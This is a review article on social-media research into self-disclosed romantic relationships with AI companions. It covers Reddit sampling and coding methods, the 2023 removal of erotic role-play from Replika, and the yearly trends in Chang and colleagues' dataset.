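# Self-disclosed romantic relationships with AI companions: what studies of social media have found

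## What counts as a disclosed AI romance and how researchers find one

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend, confidant or partner. Some users formed such attachments to ELIZA, a text-only program of the 1960s, as Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi note in *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance. Replika, an app that its maker markets for companionship, launched in 2017. It had over 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Some people call their chatbot a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse, and some of them write about it in public, mostly on the discussion site Reddit. Since 2022 researchers have collected thousands of these posts to learn what people say about these relationships and what good or harm they report.

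A romance is self-disclosed when a poster says, in the first person, that they have a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. Researchers who work from these statements do not see the poster's chats with the companion, and they rarely know the poster's age or circumstances.

### Kinds of chatbot

A chatbot is a companion if someone uses it as one, whatever its maker intended. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companions that can act on their own initiative, similarly distinguishes companions from assistants only by their relational purpose, since both increasingly run on the same software. Legal definitions depend instead on a system's design, marketing or capabilities. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" and excludes those that companies mainly design and market for efficiency,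 research or technical help. The test in California's law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is whether a system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A person in love with ChatGPT therefore has a companion in the ordinary sense and probably under California's law, but ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, could argue that New York's definition doesn't cover it.

Companion apps are commercial products built for relationships. Replika gives each user one customisable partner, an animated figure in its own room. Nomi also centres on a single partner, though subscribers can create more. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

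Character role-play apps such as Character.AI offer a catalogue of characters, many written by other users. A user can play a scene with one character and then move on to another. These apps overlap with companion apps. Rauh and colleagues set out to study apps with a single companion, then widened their scope because most apps that advertised "companions" allowed several characters.

Some users turn general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude into partners. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of race-coded companions, describes people prompting ChatGPT to take on a personality and a social role. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. They found people confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika as a writing assistant.

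The forum a study examines largely determines which of these products it finds. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum open to AI partners on any platform. The researchers' software found ChatGPT or OpenAI in 36.7% of posts and Replika, whose users have their own forums, in 1.6%.

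### Why people disclose on Reddit

Reddit consists of subreddits, topic-based forums written r/name, each with its own rules and moderators. Members write posts and comment beneath them, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. Reddit ranks posts by votes and age. According to *What Is Reddit?*, if two posts have a score of 8, the newer one ranks higher, so a post needs an ever-higher score to stay at the top as it ages.

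Members write under usernames that need not be linked to their legal names, and Chang and colleagues cite this pseudonymity as a reason people discuss sensitive matters there. AI romance is sensitive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that many members hid the relationship from family and friends. One wrote that it had been impossible to tell anyone at work or at home. Manoli and colleagues review earlier research that found the same reluctance among Replika users, some of whom had faced bad reactions when others found out.

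People who post frankly under a pseudonym are still performing for an audience. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, a study of 5,504 posts from AI companion forums, describes public narration as a social act in which people manage an identity and respond to the group's norms. For example, the moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, so a low count of such posts there would tell researchers little about what members believe. Outsiders also read these posts. PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3* reports that Reddit's logged-out visitors grew by 24% in a year and its logged-in users by 14%.

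### What a post can stand for

A study can count posts, authors or relationships, and the totals differ. Chang and colleagues ended with 3,292 posts by 2,817 authors. About nine in ten authors posted once, while one wrote 80 posts, so any percentage of posts gives that person 80 times the weight of most others. Relationships are harder to count because one author may have two partners, or may rebuild the same partner on another platform. Researchers also can't tell from a single 2021 post whether the relationship lasted a week or four years.

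Pataranutaporn and colleagues write at one point that 72.1% of users are single, but the figure is a share of posts, not users. It includes every post whose author did not mention a human partner.

Researchers can also mistake what a post describes. Three invented examples show how. The first poster has a relationship that he or she considers real:

> Eight months with Rowan today. I told my sister about him last night and she hung up on me.

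The next is writing fiction with a chatbot:

> My knight finally confessed to me in the castle scene and then the bot forgot his name. Any tips?

The last has no chatbot partner at all:

> My roommate says good night to his Replika girlfriend. Do a lot of people do this?

Comments about someone else's bot are the easiest of these to exclude. Fabes's coding rule explicitly excluded them, counting "My companion and I love each other" as the poster's own relationship but not "His bot says she loves him."

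Role-play is much harder to tell apart from disclosure, because it also uses "I" and "me". Chang and colleagues quote a post from their collection of disclosed romances in which a user is alarmed that a character has turned captor. The user calls him "my oc", a fan fiction term short for original character, so the post reads more like an author's complaint than a partner's. Erotic role-play, a sexual or romantic scene that a user and a chatbot write together, can be either a pastime or the physical side of a relationship that the user takes seriously. Posters don't always choose between the two. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding", but also wore the rings and counted the relationship among the best of their life. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used software to label posts and found conscious role-playing in 7.5% of them, but a yes-or-no label doesn't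 describe cases like that wedding well.

### From users to posts

The percentage in a published study is the result of several selections. Some chatbot users have a romance, and some of those write about it. Readers vote some of the posts up, researchers retrieve some through a search, and a coder labels those. A selection effect arises at any stage where the remaining posts differ systematically from the relationships they are supposed to represent.

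Only some chatbot users have a romance with a chatbot, and researchers need surveys to estimate how many because they can't tell from posts. Anyone who treats romance posts as representative of chatbot users in general will overestimate how attached those users are.

Most people with an AI partner probably never post about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults, 26% used Reddit, according to Tubefilter's *Reddit surges as generation gaps persist in annual survey* (2025). Fabes describes the site's users as younger, more male and more technically minded than the population. They post when they have something to announce or complain about. When a company makes a change that alters or ends users' existing relationships, called a disruption, many of them have reason to post on the same day.

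Forum posts can give a misleading view of AI relationships when some people are more likely to post than others. Suppose that 1,000 people have AI partners, and 900 are content and 100 are in distress. If 1% of the contented people and 10% of the distressed people each post once, a forum receives 9 contented posts and 10 distressed ones, so more than half of the posts come from a tenth of the relationships.

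The direction of this bias depends on the forum. People also use product forums to get help, so those forums attract reports of faults and complaints. A supportive forum such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI attracts happy announcements, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that it probably misses people who had a bad experience and left. Both kinds of forum probably under-represent relationships that are merely pleasant or are fading.

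Voting then makes the posts that a forum's members already like more prominent. Reddit's official data service let the MIT researchers retrieve only the 1,506 top-ranked posts, and they expect popular or sensational experiences to be overrepresented compared with mundane and ambivalent ones. Where members welcome good news, this presumably skews the sample towards reports of benefit. Chang and colleagues instead downloaded the complete post histories of their chosen subreddits from an archive, so votes did not determine which posts they collected.

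### Searching for disclosures

A full archive can run to more than a million posts, too many to read, so researchers filter it by keywords. Two measures describe how well a filter works. Precision is the share of retrieved posts that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant posts that the filter retrieves. If a forum holds 1,000 disclosures of romance and a search returns 400 posts, 380 of them disclosures, precision is 95% and recall is 38%. Stricter filters usually have higher precision but lower recall.

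Chang and colleagues favored precision over recall. They sorted 14,904 candidate posts by strength of match, kept 3,383 in which a first-person phrase such as "my AI partner" appeared close to a word for a companion, and dropped 10,540 weaker matches. To check an earlier, narrower search, they read 142 of its 709 results and judged all 142 relevant, which supports the precision of that search. They would have had to read the discarded posts to measure recall, and they acknowledge that the filter probably missed some romances.

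The posts that a filter like this misses are unlikely to be a random sample. It catches people who label the relationship, but it can miss someone who writes only "Kasper and I had a quiet weekend", which may be how the most settled partners write. The word lists can also bias the collection. For the narrow search, Chang and colleagues used four lists of phrases for the stages of a relationship. Two of the lists covered conflict and break-up, with entries such as "deleted my Replika" and "bug ruined our chats". The language patterns for the wider search came from the posts found in the narrow one, so the collection may over-represent relationship trouble and technical faults.

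Fabes instead searched for terms that suggest attachment and feeling, such as "soulmate", "can't live without" and "my Replika", but fewer than half of the posts retrieved concerned the poster's own relationship. Fabes also took at most 100 posts for each search term in each subreddit, which limits how much larger subreddits can outweigh smaller ones. No community supplied more than 18% of that sample, whereas five subreddits supplied 93.6% of Chang and colleagues' posts. Because the search terms and sampling differ, the average post represents different material in each study.

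### Sorting and labelling

A topic model is a program that groups texts by similarity of wording or meaning. BERTopic, the version Chang and colleagues used, turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then divides the posts into clusters. People read a sample from each cluster and name it. The number of clusters depends on how the researchers choose it, so it isn't a finding about AI romance. Chang and colleagues tried values from 10 to 50 and chose 29, which scored best on a measure of coherence, while the MIT team used a different rule and got six. Chang and colleagues' model also put each post under only one topic, so a post about a heartbreaking software fault would count as either technical or emotional, but not both.

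An LLM coder is a large language model that sorts posts into categories in place of a human reader. Researchers give it written instructions and one post at a time. Fabes used three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and took the majority answer. One label was emotional valence, meaning whether the feeling expressed in a post is positive, negative, mixed or absent. The models had to point to the words that justified their choice, which helps prevent them from inventing feelings but makes them miss those a poster implies without naming. Labels for harm have the same weakness. Emotional dependence, for instance, means reliance on an AI companion that the user finds hard to reduce or is distressed to lose. A coder assigns this label based on what the poster wrote. It is not a diagnosis, and a poster who doesn't mention dependence may still have it.

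To test whether labels are more than one reader's whim, researchers compare two or more coders. Raw agreement flatters them, since two coders who both answer "no" nearly every time will agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two coders agree on 90% of posts and each says "yes" half the time, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90% of posts but each says "no" to nine in ten, chance would give 82% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.44.

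Fabes reports kappas of 0.49 for whether a post concerned the poster's own relationship, 0.47 for valence and 0.60 for topic, and attributes these moderate values to one category being much more common than the others. That explanation is somewhat convincing for valence, since most posts contained no emotion, but not for the relationship label, which split 45 to 55. For that label, the published figures imply that any two models agreed on about 73% of posts, compared with roughly half by chance, so the models did disagree about whose relationship a post described. Fabes also labelled 125 posts without seeing the models' answers and matched them on about 87% of codes, which is reassuring but comes from only one human reader.

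Chang and colleagues' three reviewers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, a high value on a measure that works much like kappa but allows for more than two coders. However, they were agreeing on the themes of clusters, not on whether each post disclosed a real romance. The MIT team labeled posts with Claude Sonnet 4 and repeated the work with GPT-5-nano. Where a post could carry several labels, the overlap averaged 0.506, which means that about half of the labels given by either model were given by both. For single labels, the team reports a Spearman correlation of 0.516, but this measure is designed for ranked values and is poorly suited to categories that have no order.

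Coders can agree with each other and still misclassify a post. Three coders could all read "he proposed to me last night" as a disclosed romance when the poster was describing a scene in a game.

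## Replika users and the removal of erotic role-play in 2023

Research on self-disclosed romantic relationships with AI grew largely out of Replika's forums. The best-known case dates from February 2023, when the company behind the app stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Users responded with thousands of posts, many about grief. Researchers have since used posts, surveys and experiments to study whether these users mourned a partner or missed a feature they had paid for.

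### Romance as a paid feature

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika after her best friend died in a car accident, according to UnHerd (2023). De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that her company, Luka, offered basic conversation for free and sold access to the other features for $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or about $300 for life. Subscribers could make the companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

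In *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022) studied a Replika forum of about 30,000 members when the girlfriend setting was still new. Most contributors paid for the romantic mode. Between January and May 2021, the researchers collected 110 of the forum's top-voted posts, with an average of 25 comments each. The users, mostly men, wanted a bot girlfriend who accepted their "training" but also seemed to have a mind of her own. They wanted her to be sassy, sexually confident and caring, to share their taste in video games, and never to hurt them. Canned replies spoiled the effect. Depounti and colleagues argue that these men were repeating old fantasies of control over women and technology while believing they had created something personal.

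That interpretation explains the mixture of obedience and independence well, but it is hard to check because the researchers replaced direct quotations with composites to protect posters. The wish for wit and a good memory is also not limited to men who want a girlfriend. There is a good deal of loneliness in the same threads, where most users said they had no girlfriend and many wanted tenderness more than sex.

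In 2021, two years before the removal of erotic role-play, members of Replika forums were already complaining that filters on explicit language made role-play feel tame. They also used the name "Post-Update Blues" for the period after an app update when companions became repetitive, robotic and unlike themselves. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) examined 582 posts about mental health, written on r/Replika between 2017 and 2021, and found that some users felt their Replika had needs they had to meet.

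### February and March 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Luka added age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the order. According to The Decoder, Kuyda said that with more powerful models the company could not offer unfiltered chat and still make it "really safe for everyone". Users replied that Replika's own advertisements had promised them sexual content. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) found that other users had complained about unwanted sexual behaviour in app-store reviews.

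The date of the removal is less certain than the date of the order. De Freitas and colleagues use February 3 for both, but they note that Luka may have adjusted its filters several times afterwards. Users discovered the change when companions that had reciprocated the day before answered "let's change the subject". According to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'*, some users also reported that their Replikas had memory lapses. Moderators of the Replika subreddit posted links to suicide hotlines. PC Gamer described users eulogising their partners, and Gizmodo's *Replika's Companion Chat Bot Reportedly Loses the Sex and Leaves Fans Despondent* reported a petition to bring the feature back.

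Six weeks later, the Reuters reporter Anna Tong profiled the best-known of the affected users in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker, had turned to Replika when the pandemic closed his business. His companion, Lily Rose, began as a friend, but the relationship quickly became romantic and then erotic, and it lasted three years. After the update, Butterworth called her "a shell of her former self" (quoted in UnHerd).

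On March 24 Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original Replikas, with erotic role-play restored. People who had joined later did not get this option. De Freitas and colleagues write that the change came "just a month later", but by their own dates it took seven weeks. Fabes quotes a message in which Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, told users that after the update their Replika's "personality was gone, and gone was your unique relationship". This is weak evidence of what had happened inside the software, because Kuyda was trying to win back angry customers and had good reason to adopt their description of events.

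### What the posts show

To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues downloaded every archived post from January and February 2023 in subreddits with "replika" in their names, a total of 12,793 posts by 3,784 people. They compared posts from before and after February 3, using software to label each one as positive, negative or neutral. The forums averaged 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards.

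Much of that sixfold rise in negative posts came from a fourfold increase in posts overall. The share of posts that were negative rose less, from about 25% to 38%. The software also labelled more posts "joyful" after the update, but when the researchers read these they found sarcasm, tricks for getting round the filter and nostalgia for the old companion.

Word searches gave a different impression from the press coverage. Posts with a phrase from a mental-health list, such as "PTSD" or "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, while posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Refund posts outnumbered mental-health posts by five to one, which suggests a consumer protest more than mourning. But many users were grieving and had also lost money. One wrote, "I'm angry, grieving, and want revenge". The list also catches only fixed phrases, so it would miss someone who wrote about crying every night.

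Hanson and Bolthouse (2024) also studied Reddit posts about the removal. De Freitas and colleagues credit them with an early suggestion that such changes make users less willing to pay and more likely to want refunds. However, Hanson and Bolthouse looked only at posts written after the removal, so they had no baseline for comparison.

Li and Zhang (2024) studied a broader range of r/Replika material, including images as well as text. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the themes ranged from intimacy and customisation to transgressive desires and breakdowns in communication, and users felt supported by the companion but were dissatisfied with how inauthentic it was. The users who posted in February often both grieved for a partner and felt cheated as customers.

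Posts written during a protest have further limits as evidence. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts rather than individual users, so some of the change may come from newcomers or from members who seldom posted before. Users who didn't mind the update had little reason to write about it. Those who did write wanted Luka to reverse its decision, and a post about losing a loved one puts more pressure on a company than one about losing a subscription benefit. Sincere posts can be affected too, because people who read hundreds of posts about mourning in a week will probably use the same word in their own.

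These posts also cannot show how long the distress lasted, because the data end on February 28, more than three weeks before the restoration. Moderators were right to take talk of suicide seriously, but a researcher cannot tell from a post how much danger the writer was in or how they had been before the update.

### Identity discontinuity

Replika's companions never went offline, so users mourned something they could still open and talk to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 disruptions, cites Replika for this reason. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this grief to identity discontinuity, the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual after a change.

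De Freitas and colleagues drew on research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person. In one study, participants considered a pill that would permanently alter a single part of someone's mind. They were most likely to say the person had become someone else if the pill altered morality, followed by personality, then memories, desires and perception. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative disease likewise reported the greatest break in identity when the disease damaged the patient's moral faculties. The traits that matter most to identity seem to be those that govern how a person treats others. Therapists use the term "ambiguous loss" for the grief of someone whose partner is physically present but psychologically absent, as in dementia. De Freitas and colleagues expected users to feel a similar grief when an AI companion suddenly refused intimacy.

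In April and May 2023 they surveyed 145 Replika users, recruited on Reddit, who had noticed the update. The more strongly respondents agreed that their Replika "was not the same Replika as before the change", the more strongly they agreed that they had mourned the original. In the statistical model, the coefficient was 0.67 for this link and 0.64 for the link between believing the Replika had changed and having sought or considered a refund.

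The questionnaire's wording assumed much of the theory. Respondents rated the statement "I mourned the loss of my original Replika", which presupposes that there was an original and that it had gone. Their free comments were more restrained. Two coders found mourning in 28% of them, and a clear sense of loss in about two thirds of those, or just under a fifth of all comments. However, respondents who had just rated a statement about mourning may have seen no need to repeat it. Roughly a quarter of the comments described the companion as having become a completely different AI. Some seem to be about more than a missing function, such as one about being "treated coldly, like a stranger". Nearly nine in ten respondents saw their Replika as a partner, a far higher proportion than among Replika users in general, so the survey over-represents the users with the most to lose.

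### A partner or a feature

Gizmodo quotes a Reddit user who insisted that this was not a story about people "being angry they lost their 'SextBot'". This testimony deserves some weight, but the user obviously did not want to look ridiculous. Better evidence would come from users who experienced only one of the two losses, either losing the feature but keeping the same companion, or finding the companion changed when they had kept the feature or never had it.

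In the survey, 81% of respondents said they had gone back to their original Replika, but this doesn't show whether they wanted the old personality or the erotic role-play, because the offer restored both. According to the website Sex and Psychology, long-time users find the restored role-play more "vanilla" and less accurate in its responses to some advances, which could be a complaint about a partner or about a product. Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick (2025) asked 29 people who used the romantic setting, 20 men and 9 women aged 16 to 72, open-ended questions about how committed they were, how talking to a chatbot compared with talking to people, and how they had handled changes in the relationship. Their answers can show how someone makes sense of a change, but not how common any reaction was, because the sample was only 29 volunteers.

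During the "Post-Update Blues" of 2021, users complained that their companions had stopped being themselves, although the romantic mode was still on sale. In the 2023 survey, the link between a changed identity and mourning also held among the 17 respondents who had set their Replika to friend or "see how it goes", though that is a very small group.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments, which allowed them to vary one factor at a time, unlike studying posts. They recruited users of AI companions from Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to imagine that the company had updated their app. Some read that nothing had changed. Others read that the companion had become cold and turned down attempts to spend time together, but otherwise thought and acted as before. None of the descriptions mentioned sex. Participants then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn the original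 companion.

| Imagined update | Mourning after the update | Mourning with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold; user has the free version | 45 | 8 |
| Companion turns cold; user has paid for life | 59 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold; no way back | 51 | 8 |
| Companion turns cold; user may restore the original | 39 | 16 |
| Companion understands language better | 21 | 14 |
| Companion is in love with over 600 other users | 40 | 14 |

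The first two rows come from an experiment with 340 participants, the next two from one with 320 and the last two from one with 302. Coldness alone raised mourning by around 40 points, so a companion's manner can matter to users even when they haven't lost a sexual feature. The last row is even stronger evidence, because mourning rose by 26 points although the company had removed nothing and had nominally improved the product.

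The two final rows also complicate the theory. Participants who imagined that the companion's language skills had improved agreed much more than the control group that it was no longer the same companion (46 against 18), but they barely mourned it. People can apparently accept that a companion has become someone else as long as the new one treats them as well as the old one did. They seem to be hurt by the damage to the relationship, and the break in identity seems to be part of that damage or a way of describing it.

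Payment slightly complicates the result. Participants who imagined having a lifetime subscription reported more mourning than those who imagined using the free version, even when the companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to investment in the relationship, but it could equally mean that some people express annoyance about money by agreeing with statements about mourning.

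To address a version of this objection, the same researchers asked 120 other Replika users to imagine permanently losing each of seven things. Participants rated their disappointment before their mourning, so that they would be less likely to report simple disappointment as mourning. Losing Replika scored 75 for disappointment, no different from losing a favourite app. It scored 64 for mourning, compared with 54 for the app, 52 for a car and 75 for a pet. The mourning ratings for Replika therefore reflect more than disappointment. But the same people gave a favourite brand 47 for mourning, and few of them can have meant the kind of grief that follows the death of a spouse. The study did not ask about losing a person, so it cannot support the abstract's claim that users form "human-level relationships" with their companions.

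These experiments all used imagined updates, and none described a companion that stops sexual role-play but stays as warm as before, which is the one case that would settle the question. Until someone tests that, the fairest reading of 2023 is that many users reacted to a change in how their companion treated them, and that for people like Butterworth sex had become part of that treatment. Luka's filter removed the feature by making the companion refuse its user, so users experienced its loss as a rejection.

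## Reddit disclosures of AI romance from 2017 to 2025

*Technically Love*, by Chang and colleagues, examines posts by people who disclosed a romance with an AI companion on 24 subreddits between July 2017 and August 2025. The researchers concluded that most of these posts concern software, company rules and misbehaving bots, that few are mainly affectionate, and that affection has become less common over the years. Their description of the subjects is roughly right, though it probably overstates the technical side. Their conclusion about change is much less certain, because the mix of forums changed at the same time.

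### From 1.4 million posts to 3,292

The researchers first searched Reddit for communities that matched dozens of terms, from "replika" and "aidating" to "waifuai" (a waifu is an anime fan's fictional wife). They then used an automated yes-or-no screen to keep those mainly about romantic or sexual relationships with AI, based on each community's description and a sample of its post titles. The screen was loose enough to admit r/lonely, a general forum for lonely people. After screening, 72 candidate subreddits remained, 12 of which had at most one post.

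| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Complete histories of the other 60 subreddits | 1,383,641 |
| After removing blank, very short and partly non-English posts | 1,199,149 |
| With a first-person word, a companion word and a relationship word | 20,155 |
| Also with a phrase for a stage of a relationship ("seed" posts) | 709 |
| Found by searching all 1,199,149 posts for patterns from the seed posts | 14,904 |
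| Strong matches among those | 3,383 |
| Analysed | 3,292 |

The count drops to 709 and then rises because software extracted 11 language patterns from the seed posts, added 65 with similar meanings, and searched the whole cleaned archive again. The researchers kept only strong matches, in which a first-person phrase appeared within 80 characters of a term for a companion. Of the 14,904 results, 981 did not match at all.

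Chang and colleagues reported a total of 3,383 posts in the abstract of their March 2026 preprint and 3,292 in the version published that July. The difference is a cluster of 91 posts with no common theme, which they left out of the analysis.

### Why 0.27% is not a prevalence

The filter found disclosures of AI romance in 3,292 of 1,199,149 posts, which is 0.27%, or about one in 364. This figure measures how often people disclosed an AI partner in words the filter recognised, not the share of people on these forums who have one. If the 10,540 weaker matches that the researchers set aside are included, the total is 13,923 posts, or 1.16%. Nobody has checked how many of the weaker matches are real disclosures, so the true share of posts could lie almost anywhere between the two percentages, or above them if the filter missed many disclosures.

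Counting people instead of posts also changes the result. The 3,292 posts came from 2,817 of the 391,191 authors in the full archive, so the filter caught disclosures from 0.72% of authors. This percentage doesn't measure how common romance was, because someone might mention a Replika husband once and then write many posts about other topics, or never mention him because everyone on the forum already knows.

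For these reasons, 0.27% is best treated as a minimum for explicit disclosure. This assumes that the 3,383 strong matches really are disclosures, and some may not be. The researchers checked 142 posts and found all of them relevant, but that check covered the seed posts, not the larger set. As they describe the final rule, a strong match needs a phrase such as "I talk to" near a term specific to AI companions, but it doesn't need a word for romance, so "I use Character.AI" might count.

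Chang and colleagues print one sample post for each of their 28 topics. Of the ten samples from the technical theme, seven mention neither romance nor sex. One person cannot load Character.AI on a phone, another has been logged out, and another asks at what level a Replika becomes more realistic. The researchers edited the samples and shortened some, so a few of the full posts may have mentioned romance. But if the samples are typical, the dataset of posts about AI romance includes many ordinary customer complaints, mostly in the technical theme, which is its largest.

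### What the posts are about

The technical issues theme accounts for 31.0% of posts. People ask about bugs, lost accounts, refunds and privacy, or wish for better voices and virtual reality. Many are clearly asking because of their relationship with an AI companion. One poster with a Replika wife wanted to make her more lifelike and complained that she repeated herself, but also wrote, "I have told her things I haven't told a soul." Another had lost a Replika of two years when an email account was hacked, and felt awful that she might think they had abandoned her on purpose.

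Platform governance, at 25.7%, covers the rules companies set and how they enforce them. Posters argued about filters on sexual content, deleted characters and what a paid subscription unlocks. One recalled having sex with an AI partner the month before, "but this month I could not even kiss her neck." Replika users in particular complained that they could not reach anyone at the company. Several people left an app over such complaints, but they usually looked for another rather than give up AI companions.

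A further 20.2% of posts describe risky or undesired behaviour by the bot. Companions forgot names and wedding dates, or changed gender without being asked. Some said they felt guilty or suicidal. Users complained of both unwanted sexual advances and lost sexual interest. One Replika boyfriend told a user that he preferred white, blonde women and would have to reconsider his feelings. A few posters suspected that human employees were typing the replies.

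In the 17.0% of posts on user behaviour and personal consequences, people write mainly about themselves, describing loneliness, break-ups, compulsive use and shame. Some wonder whether an AI romance counts as cheating. One person, who was crying and could not tell whether from pain or happiness, asked, "Is it wrong or bad to fall in love with an AI?" Another loved a Replika and worried that leaving would hurt her. Many who thought they should stop were reluctant to delete the companion.

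Only 200 posts (6.1%) fall under affectionate relationships. In these posts, users declare love, praise their AI partner as always available and nonjudgmental, and treat its memory lapses as small imperfections. One user showed off an outfit that matched her Replika husband's and asked whether other couples did the same.

The 6.1% figure is the share of posts that the topic model placed in one cluster, although Fabes summarises it as the share of explicitly positive intimate content. Each post could belong to only one cluster, so two posters who say they love their companions were counted elsewhere, the one with the Replika wife under technical and the one who feared hurting a Replika under personal consequences. The share of posts that express love must therefore be higher than 6.1%, but how much higher is unknown because the researchers did not code emotion.

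The same kind of event can also fall under different themes depending on how the poster describes it, so the themes partly reflect whom people blame. When a companion stops responding sexually, a post saying that a Replika "isn't his horny self" falls under bot behaviour, while one asking whether the company has removed erotic role-play again falls under governance. A post from a user who cried over an AI partner who seemed to have been "lobotomized" was classed under personal consequences.

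In Fabes's sample, 38.8% of posts about the poster's own bot were mainly about the relationship and 18.4% were technical. Among posts about bots in general, 43.2% were technical and 7.8% were about a relationship. Fabes says that these results replicate the pattern in *Technically Love*, and the technical share is close when the two groups are combined, at 32%. But Chang and colleagues set out to collect only people's own romances, so the fair comparison is with posts about the poster's own bot, where relationships were the most common subject.

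Part of the gap arises because Fabes searched for words of attachment and included friendship and unhappy posts in his relational category, whereas the 6.1% covers only contented romance. The customer complaints among the strong matches may explain some of the rest. By either count, people with an AI partner write a lot about faults, memory and company decisions. Whether they write more about those topics than about the relationship depends on the search terms and categories.

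### Reading the yearly trends

Chang and colleagues measured change with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 20% of a year's posts are affectionate, the odds that a post is affectionate are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The odds ratio here is one year's odds divided by the previous year's. A ratio of 1 means no change, a lower ratio means a fall and a higher ratio means a rise.

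To estimate the ratios, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each theme:

log(odds that a post belongs to the theme) = a + b × year

The odds ratio for one year is e raised to the power b. For affectionate posts b was −0.363, which gives 0.70.

| Theme | Odds ratio per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or undesired bot behaviour | 0.59 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Affectionate relationships | 0.70 | 0.64–0.76 |
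| Technical issues | 1.19 | 1.13–1.25 |
| User behaviour and personal consequences | 1.20 | 1.13–1.28 |
| Platform governance | 1.36 | 1.28–1.44 |

A ratio of 0.70 means that the odds fell by an estimated 30% a year, not that the share fell by 30 percentage points. Two invented starting shares show how large the estimated changes become over several years. If affectionate posts start at 20%, their odds fall from 0.25 to 0.175 in a year, which is a share of 14.9%, and after five years the share is 4.0%. If governance posts start at 10%, a ratio of 1.36 raises their share to 13.1% after one year and 34.1% after five.

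The confidence intervals are narrow, so none of the five trends is likely to be due to chance. But the model assumes that the odds change by the same factor every year, so it would show a sudden jump in governance complaints as part of a steady climb. Such a jump might be expected after Luka removed erotic role-play in 2023.

The analysis of trends probably starts in 2019, two years after Replika's launch, although the collection starts in 2017. The researchers excluded years with fewer than 30 posts from the regressions, and only seven posts date from 2017. Their overall test of whether themes varied by year has 24 degrees of freedom, which for five themes implies seven years of data rather than nine.

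### Whether discussion moved from intimacy to infrastructure

Chang and colleagues conclude from these ratios that discussion of AI romance moved away from intimate experience and towards the technology, its rules and its consequences. The steepest fall, however, was in posts about undesired bot behaviour, many of which were complaints. Users may have learned to blame the software's developers instead of the companion. Someone whose companion turned distant in 2020 might have asked what was wrong with the companion, but by 2024 might have suspected an update. That change would lower the share of posts about bot behaviour and raise the share about governance, even if the underlying problem were the same.

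A more serious difficulty is that the mix of forums in the collection changed over time. The earliest posts come only from r/replika, and the first matching post from r/CharacterAI dates from October 2022. Over the whole period, about 59% of posts came from forums about Replika and about 38% from forums about Character.AI. Character.AI has many characters and a strict filter, so its users have different things to write about than Replika users do.

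Chang and colleagues used the year as the only predictor in their regressions, so they cannot separate a real change in what people discuss from a change in which forums the disclosures come from. They could have added the forum as a second predictor. For example, if 10% of disclosures on Replika forums and 2% of those on Character.AI forums were affectionate every year, the overall share would fall from 10% when only Replika forums existed to 6% once each group supplied half of the disclosures.

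The paper's breakdown of topics suggests that what people post about depends heavily on the forum. All 185 posts on inconsistent and disturbing behaviour came from Replika forums, and the 145 on prompting and undesired outputs came from Replika forums and a forum for a smaller app. Those two topics make up half of the theme that declined most. The 84 governance posts about deleted bots and chats came only from Character.AI forums. As Character.AI users arrived, the share of posts about bot behaviour would tend to fall and the share about governance to rise, even if Replika users kept posting about the same things.

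Two smaller factors could also contribute to the apparent decline in affection by 2025. The collection includes 204 posts from r/ReplikaOfficial, starting in December 2023. Fabes excluded that forum because the company runs it and it consists largely of announcements and moderated support threads, which would favour technical subjects in the later years. The collection's 24 subreddits also don't include r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people may have posted some of the missing affection. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of users' disputes with platforms over their companions, that forum has more than 75,000 members, whose partners mainly run on ChatGPT.

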